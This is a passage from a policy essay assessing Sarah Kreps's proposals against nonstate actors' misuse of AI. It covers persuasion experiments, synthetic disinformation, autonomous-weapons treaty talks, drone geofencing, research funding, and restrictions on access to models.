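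Most of the persuasive effect fades. In an earlier set of British experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), around 40% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

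A nonstate group would also have trouble getting people into such a conversation. Hackenburg's participants were paid, and half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. People can stop reading a planted article after the headline or ignore a message from a stranger's chatbot.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without disclosing that it was doing so. It moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, as an actual propagandist would, so the difference reflects how much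 argument people heard as well as how openly they heard it.

Argyle (2025) found that persuasive AI changed attitudes, but tailoring the message or letting people interact with the AI added little to the effect of one generic message. The chatbot's ability to answer objections and adapt to each person may therefore explain little of the difference. The finding also offers little support for Kreps's related prediction in 2021 that AI would allow ever finer psychological targeting. If that is right, an article could work nearly as well as a conversation, provided people read it attentively. Persuasion would then be limited by people's attention, which a language model does not supply.

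This may explain why there is so little sign of AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if the technology worked as well in public life as in studies, its effects should be visible by now. That is a reasonable challenge, although successful covert influence would be designed to be hard to see. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, argues more cautiously that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they move public opinion.

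Even if persuasive AI did work, nonstate actors would not necessarily benefit most. Hackenburg and colleagues think it may favour corporations, political campaigns and states that already spend heavily on influence, though it could also help small charities and activists compete. Here too, if AI multiplies existing capabilities, it may help the stronger side more, since a government has far better means of reaching the public than a militia does.

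### Can volume alone destroy trust?

Kreps also argues that a flood of misleading content does harm "whether or not individuals can discern" what is false, because people who no longer know what to believe become cynical about the media and democratic institutions. This would suit a weak group well, since it would need only to spread such content, without persuading anyone.

The GPT-2 experiments did not test whether prolonged exposure to synthetic text makes people doubt accurate reporting. Each participant read one story, and the first two experiments included no questions about trust in the media. A proper test would expose people to different amounts of synthetic text over weeks or months and then measure whether they still believed accurate reporting.

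Kreps cites a 2020 experiment in which Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake (a synthetic video of a real person) of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain participants trusted news on social media less. This supports the idea that disinformation can reduce trust by making people uncertain, but the experiment tested one striking video rather than a large volume of ordinary text.

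People may also lose trust because they have heard so much about AI fakes. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues ran an experiment with 897 Canadian adults and found that information about generative AI made news less believable to them. A fall in trust therefore does not by itself show that the fakes caused it, and well-meant public warnings may be partly responsible. Kreps's experiment with warnings cannot settle this, because she and her colleagues attached them only to synthetic stories.

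The two arguments are also in tension. A group that wants people to believe its message is worse off if they stop believing anything. General distrust is more useful for paralysing a government than for recruiting.

### Terrorist propaganda

Kreps's examples of terrorist disinformation come from Kashmir, where she says militant groups used fake videos and photographs to incite young people. She does not say that AI produced the images or videos. Her source is a news report of what the regional government told India's Supreme Court while arguing against restoring 4G internet, so the government had a reason to stress the danger.

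Clearer cases followed in 2023, when Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps companies remove terrorist material, said it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist spaces online. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Islamic State supporters were making news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Islamic State had produced polished videos a decade earlier without such tools, but it had territory and a media department then. AI gives its scattered supporters some of the production capacity that the organisation lost.

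Neither example shows that the material recruited anyone. The persuasion experiments are of limited help here because they mostly measure average changes in opinion, and a terrorist group needs very few converts. If a million people saw a video and ten of them joined, the average viewer's opinion would hardly have moved. The risk of recruitment depends on how often AI produces a large change in one person. Costello and colleagues found that large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory than when it promoted one, which is mildly reassuring. However, their participants were ordinary Americans who were unsure about a theory, not people already drawn to a violent movement.

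## Which responses does Kreps propose, and would they work?

Kreps rejects bans and proposes milder measures, which would apply more to companies and governments than to nonstate groups. They could make some attacks harder, mainly for people with little skill or money. Two of them have since fared poorly. The dominant maker of consumer drones dropped its enforced no-fly zones in the United States, and Congress authorised a large increase in research funding but has not provided most of the money.

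### Her case against bans

Kreps rules out banning AI altogether because ordinary people use it everywhere, for instance when an email program suggests the end of a sentence. She also doubts narrower bans on "unacceptable" uses, which the European Union was proposing in 2021. The EU defined these as uses that pose "a clear threat to the safety, livelihoods and rights of people", which Kreps thinks is too vague to stop the technology from spreading.

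The phrase is vague, but the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lists the practices it prohibits. The Act's limited reach makes it less useful for Kreps's purposes. It covers companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, exempts military systems, and cannot be enforced against a militia in the Sahel.

Her objections to a ban on autonomous weapons are more substantial. She calls the choice facing states "something of a prisoner's dilemma", in which each side gains by breaking an agreement, even though both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. She gives no numbers, but these payoffs have that form. State A's payoff comes first, and payoffs run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

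| | State B holds back | State B develops the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A develops the weapons** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by developing the weapons and 3 by holding back. If B develops them, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding back. So A develops the weapons whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

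Kreps's own wording fits a more hopeful game. She writes that states may want to develop the weapons first "unless all countries agree to abide by" a ban, which suggests that a state would hold back if it could count on the others to do so. Replacing each 4 in the table with a 2 produces that game. A now does best by holding back if B does, so the obstacle is distrust, which inspections might overcome. But inspectors would struggle with a drone like the Kargu-2, which looks the same in manual and autonomous mode.

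Kreps also argues that the groups she worries about would not sign a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that autonomy might save civilians because soldiers get tired and emotional. For the second point, she cites the survival of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's wife when he was assassinated. But a person fired that gun, so the case supports AI-assisted aiming, which the ban would still allow. Precision also spares civilians only when the operator wants to spare them.

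### What a treaty could still do

A treaty can stop a state from supplying a nonstate group even if the group never signs it. Kreps accepts this reasoning for norms, which she says can obstruct exports of harmful AI from states to nonstate actors. It applies equally to a ban on producing or transferring weapons. Turkey supplied the drones in the Libyan case, and groups with ties to Iran carried out more than half of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data.

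The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the nuclear controls that Zheng Lefeng describes in Chan and colleagues, was aimed mainly at states. Zheng warns that nobody can simply copy these controls for AI. A treaty could help control weapons from arms factories if the supplying states joined and complied, but it could do little about a hobby drone on which someone has installed a downloaded vision model.

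Kreps's pessimism about the negotiations has held up. In 2021 she counted 28 governments in favour of a ban, with the United States and Russia blocking any binding agreement. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Support has grown since 2021. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from a draft text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

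The convention's review conference in Geneva nevertheless ended on 21 November 2026 without starting negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a draft at about two in the morning on the final night proposed to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 to do so and did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

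Løvold, whose publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group, blames both the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty.

The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of antipersonnel mines did in 1997. Russia and the United States would probably not join. Kreps predicted something similar when she wrote that the signatories would be the states least likely to use these weapons. The treaty would still bind any arms exporter that joined.

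### Limits built into drones

Kreps's alternatives to a ban differ in whom they bind and how they might reach a nonstate group.

| Measure | Whom it binds | How it could reach a nonstate group |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into drones | Manufacturers | The group buys a drone that will not enter certain areas |
| Norms of human control | States that accept them | States refuse to export weapons that break the norm |
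| Legal pressure | States that shelter offenders | The state arrests or expels them |
| Information strategy | The government that adopts it | The group faces a better-prepared public |
| Science funding | Nobody | Researchers and trained staff improve defences, years later |

Kreps's first proposal is the most practical. She wants manufacturers to build restrictions into hardware or software so that a drone cannot enter places such as a military base or the grounds of a leader's residence. The usual method is geofencing, software that compares the drone's position with a map. It works whether a person or an algorithm is steering, which is an advantage because armed groups' drones have made little use of AI so far.

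The Chinese company DJI, which dominates the consumer drone market, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Two years later Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a law requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America. Leswing (2015) reported in Fortune that the bill had stalled, but thought this might not matter because the industry seemed willing to address the problem itself.

DJI was willing to block flights in no-fly zones for about ten years. On 13 January 2025, it changed the no-fly zones in its US apps to warning zones (DJI, 2025). A pilot who enters one now gets an alert and can fly on. The company had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the EU a year earlier.

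DJI explains that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had never required geofencing. Regulators had preferred measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate. The zones also delayed public safety agencies on lifesaving work and pilots with instant official approval to fly near an airport, because DJI still had to review their applications by hand. DJI's map did not always match the US regulator's. The company denies any political motive and says the change in Europe produced no evidence of greater risk.

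These reasons make sense for a company whose customers are mostly law-abiding, so Kreps's proposal would need to be legally required. The manufacturer gets the complaints from delayed pilots, while other people benefit when an attack is prevented.

Compulsory geofencing would still do little to stop a determined group. DJI designed its system to prevent accidental flights, and an attacker can alter the software, buy another brand or build a drone from parts. The Register reported in 2017 that DJI had extended its no-fly zones over much of Iraq and Syria, apparently because of Islamic State. The group's drone programme faltered that year, but Hennigan credited air strikes, so it is unclear whether the zones helped. Geofencing would probably work best against a lone attacker who buys a drone in a shop and does not know how to modify it.

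### Norms and legal pressure

Kreps also wants states to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes the final decision to use lethal force. She cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which calls for human control and judgement wherever AI puts lives at risk. But she concedes that such norms "cannot be guaranteed to be followed by nonstate actors".

This concession undercuts her earlier claim in the same report that ethical standards would let democracies hold nonstate actors accountable. A group that bombs civilians already breaks a much older and stronger norm, and prosecutors can charge its members without a rule about algorithms. A norm requiring a human in the loop would also permit most of what armed groups now do with drones. JNIM's pilots steer by remote control, so a human is in the loop throughout. Even an officer who approves one of Lavender's targets after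 twenty seconds would technically comply.

Some armed groups do care about norms, especially those that hope to govern. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded dozens of such groups to sign pledges against antipersonnel mines. A similar pledge on autonomous weapons might appeal to a rebel movement seeking recognition, but it is unlikely to appeal to Islamic State.

Where a state sponsors or tolerates offenders, Kreps mentions asking it to prosecute them, imposing economic sanctions, and indicting the offenders. These measures can work only if the state is able to act. A government that has lost territory to insurgents cannot arrest them there, even under foreign pressure.

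Hackers are a better target for such pressure because they often live under a functioning government, but that government may not want to help. Brookings mentions evidence that the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack operated from the former Soviet Union without collaborating with Russia. The US Justice Department seized $2.3 million of the ransom without needing to arrest anyone. Pursuing the money may be more promising than pressuring the host state.

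### An information strategy

Kreps prefers a proactive strategy against disinformation over removing posts one at a time. Her example is draft legislation from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that would have the government describe how hostile states and nonstate actors try to control the global information domain. Such a description would be useful to officials but would not by itself defend against disinformation.

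The experiments by Tulin, Costello and their colleagues suggest that it is safer for the government to correct particular falsehoods than to warn the public about AI in general.

### What became of the innovation bill

Kreps's last proposal is to spend more on science and technology. She points to a Senate bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act, which she says would authorise $190 billion and could help the country guard against AI-enabled attacks. The Senate passed it in June 2021, and a modified version became law in August 2022 as the CHIPS and Science Act.

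The new law authorised about $280 billion, but an authorisation only sets out what Congress may later spend. The act itself provided $52.7 billion, for semiconductors, and left most of the research money to annual budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), the act authorised $16.7 billion for 2025 for the foundation, which funds basic research outside medicine, but Congress provided $9.06 billion. After inflation, that was only $195 million more than in 2003.

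The act authorised $17.8 billion for 2026, while the Trump administration asked for $3.9 billion. Congress settled on $8.75 billion, according to AERA's *FY 2026 Appropriations Packages Advanced for Federal Education Research Agencies*. That is about 49% of the authorised sum. The shortfall predates this administration. The White House's request for 2024 was 19% below the act's combined targets for the research agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*.

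Even full funding might not have done much against nonstate actors. Publicly funded research can help attackers as well as defenders, since scientists usually publish it. Defenders benefit more than attackers only if they apply the results faster, and many are already slow to install patches. Training people addresses the need more directly. CyberCorps, a federal scholarship programme, pays for students to study cybersecurity and then work for the government. The act authorised $84 million for it in 2026, but the administration requested $21.7 million.

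### Controlling the models

Kreps does not consider whether AI developers should limit access to language models. This omission is surprising because her team had studied GPT-2 during OpenAI's staged release. Later writers have concentrated on limiting access.

Brookings proposed in 2024 auditing the risks and benefits of an open model before its release, with further audits afterwards. It also warned against judging a model's danger mainly by its size. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. GPT-J, which may be the basis of criminal tools such as WormGPT, took about 1.5 × 10²², or nearly 700 times fewer. Such a threshold may catch the models with the most dangerous new abilities, but it misses small models that criminals have adapted for fraud.

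The audit before release matters more than later ones, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. But the audit binds only developers in countries that require it. Kyle Chan, writing with colleagues, addresses this problem. He fears "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users go to whichever country's models have the fewest restrictions, and he proposes common US-Chinese guidelines on what models may do in cyber, chemical and biological matters. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up hotlines in case a group disguises an attack on one country as the work of the other.

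The replies in the same collection are friendly but cautious. Michael O'Hanlon doubts such steps will be enough unless the major powers stop using advanced technologies against one another. Qi Haotian recommends starting small, with safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, and helping poorer countries that lack the means to enforce rules. Zheng notes that the first official US-Chinese dialogue on AI, in May 2024, produced nothing substantive, and thinks even successful cooperation between the two countries would have to lead to wider agreements. The hotline seems easiest to justify because it could prevent a dangerous mistake without requiring either country to restrain its companies. Common guidelines would do more against misuse but would not affect open models already in circulation.

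Fishman proposes using criminal law against the misuse of AI and having the companies that host models monitor what customers do with them. Like Anthropic's reports on cybercrime, this monitoring would miss misuse by anyone who isn't the host's own customer. Fishman's commercial interest is also relevant to this proposal.

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

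In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The chosen defenders therefore had a head start of about two months, which helps software companies more than customers who are slow to install patches. The restriction was also voluntary, like DJI's no-fly zones, and did not bind other developers.

### Restriction or resilience?

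In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prepare society to withstand misuse instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They think restrictions will be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and will concentrate power in the companies that keep access. The Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, has also argued for resilience over restricted access.

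Phishing is their best example. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so even a well-designed refusal will block honest users or let criminals through. An email filter or a browser can check the sender and the link, whichever model wrote the message. Resilience also suits defense against drones, since the rising share of interceptions in Haugstvedt's data did not depend on defenders knowing who had made the drone or its software. Kreps briefly recommends better defensive tools and forensics but says little about what they would be.

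Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to prepare for its misuse. But restrictions hinder that preparation when they shut out people who would have found and fixed flaws. Brookings notes that open collaboration has been critical to stopping cyberattacks.

The case for restricting models is stronger for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill more people than any later response could save. Another way to intervene is to screen people who want to use advanced tools for making genetic material, as O'Hanlon suggests. An attacker would need those tools however good the model's instructions were.
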